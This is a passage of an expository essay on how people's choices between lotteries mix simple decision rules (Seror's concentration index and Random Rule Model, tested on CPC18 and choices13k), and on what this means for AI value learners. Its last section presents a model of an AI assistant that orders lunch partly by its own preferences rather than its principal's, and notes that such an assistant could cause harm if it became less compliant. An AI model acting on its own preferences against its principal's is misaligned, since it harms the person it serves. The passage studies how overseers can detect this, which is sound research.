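In Seror's examples, the contrast between payoffs x and y is |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + 1), so the step from 0 to 100 stands out more than the step from 100 to 200. On the high-odds menu, the contrast is 0.75 between 3 and 0, and 0.125 between 3 and 4. Someone who follows the salience rule therefore focuses on the case where the gamble fails, and takes the sure 3. On the low-odds menu, if the two draws are independent, the largest contrast is between 4 and 0, so she takes the chance of 4.

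When Erev and colleagues offered the menus without telling people how their lotteries turned out, 58 per cent of choices on the high-odds menu were for the sure 3, and 61 per cent on the low-odds menu were for the chance of 4. Nobody who maximises expected utility could strictly prefer both, because the low-odds menu cuts every chance of winning on the high-odds menu to a quarter, which doesn't change which lottery is better. Economists call this pattern the certainty effect, and a single rule, either salience or regret, can explain it.

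The rules are cruder than the theories behind them. For example, salience theory gives every outcome some weight, while Seror's rule uses only the most striking contrast. None of the eight rules has a number to estimate from the data. Seror leaves out probability weighting, the idea in prospect theory that people overweight small chances, because any version of it needs an estimate of how strongly they do so.

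### Scoring a person's choices

A rule is *admissible* for a choice if it ranks the lottery the person took above the other one. If she took the sure 3, the admissible rules are worst case, salience, regret, disappointment and left. The analyst assigns one admissible rule to each of her choices, which is always possible because she took either the left lottery or the right one.

Let s_f be the share of her choices assigned to rule f. The *Maximum Rule Concentration Index* is the largest sum of squared shares that any admissible assignment can reach:

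index = max Σ s_f²,

where the sum runs over the rules in the library. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index equals 1 when a single rule fits every choice, and 1 divided by the index gives an effective number of rules.

Suppose a woman makes ten choices and takes the left lottery six times. Salience fits seven of the ten, and in the other three she takes the left lottery when salience predicts the right one. If no other assignment of choices to rules gives a higher index, hers is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which corresponds to about 1.7 effective rules.

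The rules "left only" and "right only" would by themselves have given her a score of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which Seror calls the mechanical floor. Her score of 0.58 exceeds that floor by 0.06, and only this excess is evidence about salience. A second woman who took the left lottery seven times out of ten for no reason would also score 0.58, but her excess would be zero.

Each menu has two lotteries, so the floor is at least 0.5 and the effective number of rules is at most 2. The first version of Seror's paper reported that the average person behaves as if choosing between fewer than two rules, but this is nearly as true of someone who chooses by tossing a coin. The current version relies on the excess instead.

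The index is also a maximum, so it reflects the simplest account that fits the choices. A man who followed salience on half his menus and regret on the other half could score a perfect 1 if salience also predicted the lotteries he chose by regret. One rule would be enough to describe his choices, although he used two.

The index also doesn't account for noise separately. If someone takes the sure 3 on twelve occasions and the gamble on eight, the analyst has to attribute the difference to a change of rule, since each rule recommends the same lottery every time. An accidental choice may therefore be counted as a moment of looking only to the right. Seror considers noise later, when comparing the index with what noisy utility models would produce.

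Finding the best assignment is computationally hard, so Seror uses an approximate method. It takes the choices in random order and assigns each one to the admissible rule that already has the most choices. It then moves choices one at a time from rules with fewer choices to rules with more, until no move helps, and repeats this from new random orders. On 3,430 problems small enough for an exact solver, the approximate and exact answers differed by slightly less than 0.001 on average.

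### Why consistency no longer tests anything

A result in the first version of the paper matters for any method that allows people to use several rules. An example has four lotteries whose payoffs depend on which of four equally likely events occurs.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Q | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| R | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
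| S | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

A man takes lottery Q over P, R over Q, S over R, and P over S. His choices form a cycle, like those of the woman choosing between flats, so no strict ranking of the lotteries explains them. But the regret rule fits all four choices, because on every menu the lottery he takes could fall short of the other by at most 10, while the one he rejects could fall short by 30.

The regret rule values each lottery at minus its largest possible shortfall. When his choices are described by these values, he takes −10 over −30 on every menu. The choices no longer form a circle, because Q is worth −10 next to P and −30 next to R, and the description treats these as two different options.

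Seror proves that this always happens. In the first version, a rule turns the two lotteries on a menu into two *perceived* lotteries. The rule is admissible only if the perceived version of the chosen lottery strictly dominates the other by first-order stochastic dominance. That is, it must offer at least as good a chance of exceeding any given amount, and a better chance for some amount. When a rule reduces each lottery to one number, the chosen lottery must have the higher number.

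In the proof, if a perceived lottery x is revealed preferred to y, then x is at least as good as y by stochastic dominance. If a chain of such preferences returned to its starting point, every lottery in it would be at least as good as the others, which under stochastic dominance is possible only if they are all the same lottery. So the perceived choices contain no cycles, whichever rules the analyst assigns to which menus.

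Every conceivable set of choices passes this test, whereas a shopper's purchases can fail GARP. The left and right rules ensure that some assignment is always admissible, and every admissible assignment is free of cycles. The greedy planner's reward in the impossibility theorem could also vary from menu to menu. An analyst who lets each choice have its own rule needs some other way to tell a good explanation from an empty one. Seror uses parsimony, by which a set of rules explains something if a few of them cover many choices.

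### What three experiments show

The largest of Seror's three datasets, CPC18, comes from a 2018 competition in which researchers tried to predict people's choices between lotteries. It covers 686 people, and Seror analyses between 400 and 560 choices from each. CPC15 comes from an earlier competition and covers 279 people. The third dataset comes from an experiment in *Searching for the reference point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020), in which 139 people each made 70 choices between lotteries that had more possible outcomes and paid up to a week's salary.

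| Dataset | People | Average index | Average floor | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC18 | 686 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.028 |
| CPC15 | 279 | 0.525 | 0.519 | 0.006 |
| Baillon and colleagues | 139 | 0.597 | 0.582 | 0.015 |

The floor accounts for almost all of the raw score. The experiment by Baillon and colleagues has both the highest raw score and the highest floor, which is about what a person would score by choosing one side seven times in ten.

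An excess of 0.028 is small, but squaring the shares makes it look smaller than it is. If two rules cover all of someone's choices, an index of 0.517 means a split of about 59 to 41, and an index of 0.545 means about 65 to 35. Allowing for the six other rules therefore raises the leading rule's share by about six choices in every hundred. One person in ten in CPC18 has an excess of at least 0.085. The CPC15 average of 0.006 is much harder to interpret, and Seror places it at the threshold of what the method can detect.

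CPC15 is not an independent check on CPC18 either. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), by the organisers of CPC18, reports that 150 of CPC18's 270 problems came from CPC15, and *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) treats CPC15 as a subset of CPC18. Because the two sets overlap so much, the fall in the excess from 0.028 to 0.006 suggests that the result depends heavily on which problems people face.

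### Could an ordinary preference produce the same pattern?

Someone with a stable preference and some noise will also make many choices that fit one rule or another. A person who dislikes risk, for example, will often take the lottery with the higher worst payoff without thinking about worst payoffs. Seror therefore fits a utility model to each person's choices, uses the model to simulate choices from the same menus many times, and computes the index for each simulated set. The test rejects the model for a person whose real index is higher than about 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

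In CPC18, this test rejected prospect theory for 61.5 per cent of people, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance alone. Seror also checked that estimating the model's parameters from the same data does not inflate the figure.

But prospect theory is a fairly weak benchmark on these problems. In the 2015 competition, no model based on it reached the top ten, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, and the twelve best entries were all variants of the organisers' model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). BEAST combines a lottery's expected value with four tendencies: pessimism, a leaning towards treating outcomes as equally likely, attention to whether payoffs are gains or losses, and an effort to avoid immediate regret. When Seror used BEAST as the benchmark, the test rejected it for 52.9 per cent of people.

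Erev and colleagues built BEAST to reproduce 14 well-known anomalies of choice, including the certainty effect, and concluded that there is no need to assume a different process for each situation. If they are right, people may not switch rules at all, but use one process whose choices match different rules on different menus. Seror's result counts against BEAST as a complete account of about half the people in CPC18. It does not show that a mixture of rules would predict their choices better, since a model can fail to reproduce one statistic and still predict choices well. Seror's companion paper, *A Random Rule Model* (2026), addresses prediction, using weights on the rules that vary with the menu.

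The result also depends on the choice of problems. Each person in CPC18 made hundreds of choices but faced only 20 to 28 different problems, each repeated many times. The 61.5 per cent rejection rate for prospect theory comes from holding those problems fixed and testing whether the theory would have produced such concentrated choices. When Seror drew the problems at random as well, the rate fell to 23 per cent. That is still well above 5 per cent, but for many people the evidence against prospect theory would not hold with a different selection of lotteries.

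The index also misses changes over time, because it uses only the number of times a person took each lottery. Someone who alternates between the sure 3 and the gamble gets the same score as someone who takes the sure 3 at first and the gamble later, if their totals match. Seror counts this as an advantage, because learning from one round to the next cannot distort the result, but it is a drawback for a value learner. In the experiment by Erev and colleagues, 42 per cent of choices on the high-odds menu were for the gamble before people saw any results, and 65 per cent were for it in the last five rounds with feedback. People seem to have changed how they chose, or what they thought of the gamble, and the index does not reflect that change.

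A preference can explain nearly everyone's choices in the data from Baillon and colleagues. The test rejected prospect theory for 14 per cent of people. Seror then tried the model that Baillon and colleagues had proposed for their own experiment. In this model, a person judges each payoff as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and the analyst finds which of six reference points best fits that person's choices. The test rejected this model for only two of the 139 people (1.4 per cent).

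The two reference points that Baillon and colleagues found most often were the status quo and a security level, which is the most that a person can be sure of getting from a menu. The security level is 3 on the high-odds menu, so a gamble that pays nothing feels like a loss of 3, but it is zero on the low-odds menu, where no outcome can feel like a loss. A person who uses the security level therefore behaves differently on the two menus, although her attitude to gains and losses is the same. Her choices can be described as a mixture of rules or as one stable preference with a moving reference point, and the two descriptions fit about equally well.

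### Two rules and a library

Seror also asks which rules account for the excess. He always keeps "left only" and "right only", and uses a random half of the people in CPC18 to choose the best small selection from the other six. He then measures how much of the excess this selection preserves in the other half of the people, and repeats the procedure for 100 random splits.

| Rules kept besides left and right | Share of the excess preserved | Share of splits in which they came out best for their number |
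|---|---|---|
| Salience | about 40% | 100% |
| Salience, modal payoff | 71% | 95% |
| Salience, modal payoff, regret | 82% | 80% |

Adding best case as a fourth rule preserves 90 per cent. Disappointment never enters a selection of three or fewer.

The selection is very stable, and it is unlikely to be an accident of the sample because Seror scored it on people whose choices were not used to make it. But it preserves only a modest amount. Together with the left and right rules, salience and modal payoff keep 71 per cent of an excess of 0.028, or about 0.02. The 71 per cent is a share of that excess, not the share of people's behaviour that two rules explain.

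The result also depends on which rules are in the library. If the library for the flats contains only "take the cheaper" and "take the better", the woman's three choices split two to one between them, and her index is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56. Adding the rule "take the cheaper if the rents differ by more than 50, and otherwise the better" raises her index to 1, though her choices are the same. Seror's ban on rules with estimated numbers would exclude the new rule, because an analyst has to infer the 50 from her choices, but it may be the rule she follows.

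Seror proves that adding rules to a library can never lower the index, and argues that a short list of crude rules therefore gives a cautious estimate of how orderly people are. The argument holds for the excess over the floor, because adding rules does not change the floor. It does not extend to the comparison with utility models, because a new rule can also raise the index of the simulated choices, perhaps by more than it raises people's.

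A single rule explains far more of the choices in textbook examples than in these experiments. The first version of the paper pools sixteen choices from famous puzzles about risk, including the circle above, and salience fits fifteen of them, which gives an index of 0.88. Economists chose those puzzles because each shows a mechanism clearly, so the average of 0.545 in CPC18 is a better guide to the behaviour a learner would meet.

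### What a learner can do with a list of rules

Suppose a learner has found that the salience and regret rules cover most of a woman's choices, and it now has to choose for her between two lotteries that depend on three equally likely events. The first pays 20, 0 or 10, and the second pays 0, 11 or 20. Both rules favour the first. Under the regret rule, this is because the first can fall short of the second by at most 11, while the second can fall short of the first by 20. Under the salience rule, it is because the sharpest contrast is in the first event, where the first lottery pays 20 and the second pays nothing.

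Yet the lottery that pays 0, 11 or 20 has the same chances of paying 0 and 20 as the other, and pays 11 where the other pays 10, so it is better for anyone who cares only about money and the odds of getting it. The rules predict which lottery she would take, but they don't establish what she wants. She may mind finding out that she could have had 20, in which case avoiding regret is part of what she values and the learner should give her the lottery she would have taken. Or she may look for the biggest gap because that is quicker than comparing all the payoffs, and would be glad to have someone else compare them for her.

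A list of rules describes how someone chooses but doesn't rank the outcomes, as a utility function would have done if one had fitted. The learner therefore needs a further assumption about each rule before it can act on the list. Some of these assumptions are easy to make. For example, hardly anyone values the left-hand side of a screen for its own sake, so a learner could safely ignore the choices that only "left only" explains. Judging eight rules also takes less work than judging several hundred choices one by one, which is a good reason for a value learner to look for a short list of rules.

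The learner has to know which rule produced each choice, but the index allows more than one answer. This matters because a helper might reasonably respect a woman's wish to avoid regret but correct her for being distracted by a striking number. On both of the menus from Erev and colleagues, regret and salience lead to the same lottery, so her choice would not show which of the two rules she used.

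## Thousands of gambles: estimating when each rule is used

A single choice rarely shows which rule produced it, but many people's choices from many menus can show how much each rule contributes. Seror's *A Random Rule Model* assumes that people follow one randomly drawn rule for each choice, and that the odds of drawing each rule depend on the kind of menu.

### Drawing a rule instead of an option

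Each rule f has a positive weight w_f on a given menu. The probability that a person takes the left lottery is

P(left) = (sum of w_f over the rules that recommend left) / (sum of w_f over the rules that recommend either lottery).

Rules that tie drop out of both sums. The weights are

w_f = exp(α_f + β_f·z),

where z lists twelve features of the menu, such as the gap between the two expected values, the gap between the two highest payoffs and the spread of each lottery. The number α_f sets how common the rule is in general, and the numbers in β_f set how its weight changes with each feature.

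Dividing each weight by the total gives the softmax formula again, but here the only randomness is in which rule a person draws. She applies that rule without error.

The list has twelve rules. Eight come from Seror's work on the concentration index, with regret defined slightly differently, and four are close variants, such as a rule that uses the second-sharpest contrast instead of the sharpest. The rules themselves have no parameters, so fitting the model means estimating only the 143 parameters that set the weights. Seror's earlier method could fit any set of choices, but the Random Rule Model cannot fit every set, because it must give the same weights to menus with the same features.

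### Recovering the weights

Suppose there are three rules and several menus with the same features.

| Menu | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Share who choose left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Left | Right | Right | 50% |
| Second | Left | Left | Right | 80% |
| Third | Right | Left | Right | ? |

On the first menu, only rule 1 recommends left and half the people choose left, so rule 1 must have a weight of 0.5. On the second, rules 1 and 2 both recommend left and 80 per cent choose it, so their weights add up to 0.8. That leaves 0.3 for rule 2 and 0.2 for rule 3. On the third, only rule 2 recommends left, so the model predicts that 30 per cent will choose it. If 60 per cent do, no single set of weights fits all three menus, and either the list of rules is wrong or the weights differ between menus.

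The method depends on the rules selecting different lotteries on at least some menus. If rules 2 and 3 selected the same lottery on every menu, the choices would show that they have a combined weight of 0.5, but no amount of data would show how to divide it between them.

Each menu on which the rules disagree gives one linear equation in the weights. Seror proves that to find the weights of n rules, a researcher needs n − 1 independent equations of this kind, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 1. With twelve rules, that means eleven independent equations from menus with the same features. Learning how the weights change from one kind of menu to another then takes at least twelve suitably different kinds.

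No two menus in Seror's data have identical features, so he sorted them into 50 groups of similar menus. The menus gave the eleven equations in 41 of these groups, and he needed only twelve groups.

Choices from menus with identical features cannot separate the weights of all twelve rules, however. Two such menus have the same gap between their highest payoffs, so the best-case rule recommends the same side on both. So do the rules that compare the lowest payoffs, the most likely payoffs and the midpoints between highest and lowest, as well as "left only" and "right only". Because these six rules never switch sides, the choices can reveal only the combined weight of those that point left and the combined weight of those that point right.

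To separate these rules, Seror has to compare menus where, say, the highest payoff is slightly larger on the left with menus where it is slightly larger on the right, and assume that the weights hardly change between the two. He acknowledges that grouping menus this way is an approximation and requires the weights to vary smoothly. That assumption is plausible for a large crowd, but the choices themselves do not establish it.

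### Nearly ten thousand menus

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment that collected choices between gambles in thousands of pairs, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The full dataset, choices13k, has 13,006 menus. Seror uses the 9,831 in which all the probabilities were stated and people saw the results of their choices.

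For each menu, the models predict the share of choices that went to the left lottery. Seror fitted each model to 90 per cent of the menus, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives the average squared error and its square root, which is roughly how far off a typical prediction is.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
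| Neural expected utility | 0.0222 | 15 |
| Network that values each lottery by itself | 0.0192 | 14 |
| Network that sees both lotteries at once | 0.0134 | 12 |
| Random Rule Model | 0.0117 | 11 |
| Mixture of Theories | 0.0114 | 11 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.0096 | 10 |

Neural expected utility is close to what an IRL program would fit by default. A small neural network learns the utility function that best explains the choices, and the softmax formula models the noise. The network that values each lottery separately is more flexible, since it can combine payoffs and probabilities in any way. But it must give a lottery the same value whatever the alternative is, as a stable preference requires. The error falls much further when a model can evaluate both lotteries together, so no single scale of value with softmax noise describes these pooled choices well.

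The Mixture of Theories is Peterson and colleagues' own explanation of this result. It starts from prospect theory, in which the value of a lottery is

V = Σ u(x)·π(p),

where u turns each payoff x into a utility and π turns its probability p into a decision weight. The Mixture of Theories has two versions of u and two of π. Two further networks take both lotteries as input and set the proportions in which to blend the versions. If every outcome of one lottery is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips all this and predicts a fixed probability that people choose the worse one.

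The functions the model learned are easy to interpret. One utility function weights gains and losses equally, and the other gives losses more weight. One version of π leaves probabilities roughly unchanged, and the other exaggerates small ones. The highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the variability of the outcomes best predict which utility function dominates on a menu. Peterson and colleagues built the model on the hypothesis that people use different strategies for different problems, but both of its strategies still take all the payoffs into account, whereas most of Seror's rules use only one or two numbers.

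Seror's model closes 97 per cent of the gap between neural expected utility and the Mixture of Theories. It closes 83 per cent of the gap between neural expected utility and gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. The trees reached 0.0096 in Seror's own tests. He prefers his model, although it predicts slightly less well, because the trees do not divide a prediction among named rules.

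### Shuffled data and new data

A sufficiently flexible model can fit almost any data, so Seror also fitted each model to shuffled data. He reassigned the observed shares among the menus at random, which destroys any link between a menu and what people chose from it. On these data, the Random Rule Model did no better than a model that predicts the same share for every menu, whereas the Mixture of Theories eliminated about 80 per cent of the error.

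A close fit to the training data would therefore be weak evidence for the Mixture of Theories. But the errors in the table come from menus the models had not seen, where memorising nonsense does not help. The shuffling test is a reason to trust the simpler model when data are scarce, and Seror found that the simpler model did predict better than the Mixture of Theories when he trained both on smaller portions of the data.

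He then applied the fitted models, unchanged, to 180 menus from CPC18, the competition data he had used to test his concentration index. The errors were 0.0148 for the Random Rule Model, 0.0173 for the network that takes both lotteries as input, 0.0318 for neural expected utility and 0.0943 for the Mixture of Theories. On individual choices, the Mixture of Theories did worse than always forecasting 50 per cent. Such a large failure may be partly due to a technical problem in moving the model to new data, since a much less structured network from the same study performed fairly well on it.

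The result for the Random Rule Model is more informative because weights estimated from one group of people predicted another group's choices on different menus. The weights must therefore capture something general about how people choose between lotteries, though it is less clear what that is.

### What the weights measure

Seror estimated the weights in two ways. For the predictions above, he chose the numbers that minimised the error. As a check, he used the equations from each group of menus to solve for the weights, then fitted the formula for w_f to the solutions.

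| Rule | Average weight, by minimising error | Average weight, by solving the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Left only and right only | 54% | 23% |
| Salience | 9% | 23% |
| Regret | 7% | 10% |
| Modal payoff | 6% | 2% |
| Best case | 5% | 17% |
| Worst case | 5% | 13% |
| The other five | 13% | 12% |

If the formula for the weights were right, both methods would estimate the same quantities. They agree fairly well on the order of the rules but not on the amounts. The standard errors of several weights in the last column are six or seven percentage points. Seror also tested the formula directly and rejected it for nine of the eleven rules he could test. He suggests a more flexible formula as the next step.

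The largest disagreement concerns "left only" and "right only", which Seror interprets as inattention. People who take part in online experiments for small payments do sometimes click without reading. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k with laboratory data on menus where one lottery is plainly better because it stochastically dominates the other. Laboratory participants chose the better lottery between 84 and 100 per cent of the time on nearly all such menus, while online participants chose it between 62 and 97 per cent of the time.

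Thomas and colleagues then started from a network trained on the laboratory data and assumed that some online workers guessed at random while the rest chose like the laboratory participants, but less reliably. In the best fit, 27.6 per cent of workers guessed. This change added only two parameters and closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory model and one trained on the online data.

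If 28 per cent of people guess, "left only" and "right only" should each have a weight of about 14 per cent. Solving the equations gives weights of 11 and 12 per cent, which is close. Minimising the error gives 28 and 26 per cent, so about half of that weight seems to come from something other than guessing.

The formula suggests what it might be. If "left only" and "right only" were the only rules on the list, the model would reduce to

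P(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b·z))),

which is an ordinary logistic regression on the features of the menu. One of those features is the gap between the expected values. None of the twelve rules compares expected values, so a careful person who always took the lottery with the higher average payoff would appear in the results as someone who looks only left on some menus and only right on others. Seror allows that part of the weight may be leftover prediction error that these two rules have absorbed, because they apply to every menu.

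He replies that his claims are about the other ten rules. When he removed "left only" and "right only", the other weights still changed from menu to menu in broadly the same ways. But the error rose from 0.0117 to 0.0201, only slightly better than neural expected utility. A logistic regression on similar features has an error of 0.0236. Neither half of the model predicts well alone, and much of its accuracy therefore depends on the part that is hardest to interpret.

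### Does a rule that predicts well exist?

The model's clearest psychological finding concerns complexity, which Seror measures by how much the two lotteries in a menu differ beyond the difference in their average payoffs. A choice between 12 for certain and 10 for certain scores zero, because the first is always better. A choice between 10 for certain and an even chance of 20 or nothing scores 10 before he takes logarithms, because the averages are equal but the payoffs differ by 10 either way.

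The weights on "left only", "right only" and salience rise as menus become more complex. The modal-payoff rule's weight peaks at moderate complexity. The regret rule's weight is highest on the simplest menus and falls almost to zero on the most complex. Seror concludes that people compare outcomes one against another when this is easy, but become less attentive and rely on striking contrasts when it is hard.

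The result on regret could have a more mundane explanation. A menu scores zero for complexity exactly when one lottery is plainly better than the other, and on such menus Seror's regret rule always recommends the better one. Suppose the left lottery pays 20 or 10 with equal chances and the right one pays 10 or 0. Someone who takes the left lottery can never do worse than she would have done with the right one, so the regret rule recommends left. But anyone who notices that the left lottery is better will also take it, without considering regret. The rule applies to only 30 per cent of menus, so its weight may largely mark the menus where one option is clearly better.

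The same doubt applies to the other rules. On an average menu, between nine and ten of the twelve rules make a recommendation, and about six recommend the option most people chose. Menus where only one rule could explain the majority's choice make up just 0.16 per cent of the total. Predictive importance is also an unreliable guide. Removing the rule based on the second-sharpest contrast raises the error by about 5 per cent, more than removing any other rule, although its weight is only 4 per cent. In a placebo test, scrambling the rules' recommendations among menus made the predictions substantially worse, which shows that the rules contain real information. But many processes could produce recommendations that overlap with theirs.

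Noise is one candidate, since Bhatia and Loomes (2017) show in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* that random variation in a person's preferences and responses can make someone who basically maximises expected value look consistently averse to risk or fond of it. An analyst whose model allows for only some of this noise could mistake it for a rule about worst or best cases. *Noise and Bias*, a 2026 seminar paper, proposes a different mixture, in which people sometimes estimate the value of each option imprecisely and sometimes take a shortcut. That mixture includes an attempt to weigh everything up, the one process missing from Seror's list.

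### One person with several rules, or several people with one

The choices13k data used here give the share of people who chose each lottery, but not each person's choices across menus. A weight of 0.3 on a rule could mean that everyone uses it 30 per cent of the time, or that 30 per cent of people always use it and the rest never do. Both predict the same shares on every menu. Seror says that his weights describe a population and that data of this kind cannot distinguish these two cases.

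Pooling people's choices can even make stable preferences look like a rule that changes from menu to menu. Suppose a third of flat-hunters rank the flats C, B, A, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them A, C, B. Two-thirds of them then take B over A, two-thirds take C over B, and two-thirds take A over C. These majority choices form the same circle as the woman's choices in the original example, though each person has one stable ranking. The better performance of models that consider both lotteries together is therefore weak evidence that any one person's values depend on the menu. Peterson and colleagues provide slightly stronger evidence. They adjusted the Mixture of Theories to individual participants and predicted their further choices with an error of 0.058, against 0.063 for a standard form of prospect theory.

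Since the 1990s, economists have also used records of individual choices to estimate which rules people follow. El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, sorted 257 students by the rule each seemed to follow. The experimenters put four balls marked N and two marked G in cage A, and three of each in cage B. They then picked a cage at random, and the students knew whether the chance of cage A was one third, one half or two thirds. The experimenters drew six balls from the cage, putting each one back before the next draw, and asked the students which cage it was.

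A rule in this experiment consists of three cut-offs, one for each set of odds. A student who reasons correctly with Bayes's rule picks cage A if she sees more than four, three or two Ns respectively. A student who uses the representativeness heuristic ignores the odds and considers only which cage the sample resembles, so her cut-off is always three. El-Gamal and Grether considered all 512 combinations of cut-offs. They assumed that each student kept to one rule throughout but answered at random with some fixed probability, and they penalised explanations that used more rules.

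Two rules were enough to describe the students' answers. The method classed 162 students as following Bayes's rule and 95 as following representativeness, and estimated that they answered at random 30 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers would match the student's rule by chance, so students departed from their rule in about 15 per cent of decisions. Students whose pay depended on being right made fewer errors than those who received a flat fee, and more of them followed Bayes's rule.

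The two rules disagree in only two situations. In one, the chance of cage A is one third and four Ns appear, so Bayes's rule favours B while representativeness favours A. In the pooled data, 38 per cent of answers in that situation were A. That could be because a minority always ignore the odds or because everyone ignores them now and then. El-Gamal and Grether followed each student through 14 to 21 decisions, so they could use her other answers to decide which rule fitted her best.

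But their method assumes that nobody switches rules, so it cannot test whether anyone does. Some of the departures it counts as random answers may be moments when a student used the other rule. With so few decisions for each person, it also put about 15 per cent of simulated students who truly followed Bayes's rule in the wrong class.

Later work relaxed parts of this approach. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, inferred both the number and the content of the rules from the data. In a difficult task with many linked decisions, they found three types of people, including two they called near rational and fatalist. Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, modelled players who each start inclined towards one rule and move towards whichever rules have performed better. His model fitted players' guesses far better than the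 other learning models he tried, which suggests that people both differ in the rules they use and switch between rules over time.

Researchers could look for the same thing in choices between lotteries. The public file *All raw data for CPC18* contains 694,500 individual choices. Seror used the competition data to test his predictions but did not estimate separate weights for each person.

### Discounting some of the choices

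A value learner could use the weights to decide how much each choice should count. If someone takes the left lottery, the probability that she was following rule f, assuming f recommends left, is the weight of f divided by the total weight of the rules that recommend left. In the example with three rules, suppose the learner treats rule 2 as a distraction and the other two as reliable. If she takes left on the first menu, she cannot have been following rule 2, so her choice counts in full. If she takes left on the second menu, the probability that she was following rule 2 is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, so the learner could count the choice as 0.625 of a choice. It could then fit a utility function to the reweighted data, much as Horter and colleagues gave less influence to comparisons that looked biased.

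The inferred preference depends on getting the weights right. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose left on some menu, and the learner wants to remove the effect of "left only" and "right only". If each rule has a weight of 27 per cent, removing them leaves 33 points for left and 13 for right, so 72 per cent of the remaining choices favour left. If each has a weight of 12 per cent, the figure is 63 per cent. Seror's two methods give roughly these weights, so the choice of method changes how strong the preference appears.

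The learner still has to judge which rules to discount. A high weight is not enough to decide this, because common mistakes and common values can both have one. Even discounting "left only" is risky, since some of its weight may come from people who compared expected values, and the learner would be discarding their most careful choices. A rule's name can also mislead. If the learner decided that regret was irrational and discounted every choice attributed to it, it would throw out many choices in which people took the better lottery.

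Finally, the learner has to know whether a rule's weight is the share of people who always follow it or the share of occasions on which each person does. If everyone follows rule 2 on 30 per cent of occasions, the learner should discount each person's choices a little. If 30 per cent of people always follow rule 2, it should discount nearly everything those people choose and trust everyone else's choices completely. Pooled data support both policies equally, but the two could lead to opposite conclusions about what a particular person wants.

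## An assistant that follows two sets of preferences

Mixed behaviour may be easier for a learner to use when each part of the mixture is a preference ranking of the options, not just a decision rule. This can happen when an AI agent chooses on someone's behalf, sometimes following her preferences and sometimes its own tendencies. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) works out when an observer can separate her preferences from the agent's tendencies.

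### Salad, soup or burger

Suppose an AI assistant orders lunch for a woman, whom economists would call its principal. With probability α it follows her utility u, and otherwise it follows its own utility v. The probability that it orders dish x from menu S is

P(x,S) = α·u(x)/Σ u(y) + (1 − α)·v(x)/Σ v(y),

where the sums run over the dishes y on the menu. Each half is the softmax formula in Luce's notation, with u(x) standing for exp(β·V(x)), so the ratio of two utilities gives the odds between two dishes. Suleymanov calls this the Luce Alignment Model. The number α measures the assistant's *compliance*, and the similarity of u and v measures its *alignment*.

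Suppose the woman's utilities for salad, soup and burger are 6, 3 and 1, the assistant's are 1, 3 and 6, and α is 0.5. The assistant then orders as follows.

| Menu | Salad | Soup | Burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad or soup | 46% | 54% | |
| Soup or burger | | 54% | 46% |
| Salad or burger | 50% | | 50% |
| All three | 35% | 30% | 35% |

A learner that assumes one utility would infer from the first menu that the woman prefers soup to salad, and from the last that she prefers salad to soup. If it saw all four menus equally often and fitted one utility to all the choices, it would rate the dishes almost equally, with soup about 7 per cent ahead, even though the woman and the assistant each value one dish six times as much as another.

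The ranking of salad and soup changes because the burger takes 60 per cent of the orders that follow the assistant's utility but only 10 per cent of those that follow the woman's. Of the orders that still go to salad or soup, 69 per cent follow her utility, up from 50 per cent, and she likes salad.

An agent with a single Luce utility would choose salad over soup with the same odds whatever else was on the menu. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suleymanov proves that an agent with two utilities violates it on some menus unless α is 0 or 1 or the two utilities are proportional. If the model is right, a shift in the odds means the agent has a second utility.

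### When the principal also chooses

Suppose the woman sometimes orders for herself, often enough for an observer to learn u. The observer can guess a value of α, subtract her part from the assistant's orders, and check whether a single utility explains the rest. With a guess of 0.3, the remaining odds of salad against soup are 0.58 on the first menu and 0.81 on the last, so the guess is wrong. With a guess of 0.5 they are 0.33 on both. Setting the two odds equal gives

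(0.35 − 0.6α)/(0.3 − 0.3α) = (0.458 − 0.667α)/(0.542 − 0.333α).

When we multiply this out, the α² terms cancel and leave 0.104α = 0.052, so α = 0.5 is the only solution. The orders that remain from the full menu are then in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6, which is the ratio of the assistant's utilities.

Suleymanov proves that this works for any agent that fits the model and any two menus on which its odds differ. The odds of salad against burger are even on both menus, so that pair gives no information about α. Every pair of dishes whose odds differ must give the same α, between 0 and 1. An agent can fail this test, whereas every possible set of choices passed the consistency test in Seror's first version.

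If the assistant orders exactly as the woman does, the observer cannot tell whether it shares her preferences or just obeys them. As Suleymanov points out, the difference matters if the assistant later becomes less compliant. An assistant that shares her preferences would keep ordering what she likes, while one with opposite preferences could do a good deal of harm.

The method also needs a lot of data, because it relies on small shifts in probability. With 100 orders from each of the two menus, the standard error of α would be about 0.23 in this example, even if the observer knew the woman's utility exactly. With 1,000 orders from each, it would be about 0.07. A researcher can easily give an AI agent the same menu a thousand times, but few people would agree to order that many times for an experiment.

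### When only the assistant's choices are visible

Outside the laboratory, an observer may see only what the assistant orders. Swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every probability unchanged, so the observer cannot tell which utility belongs to whom, however much of this data they have. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, an observer can still recover the two utilities in all but coincidental cases. The lunch example has too few dishes for this theorem to apply.

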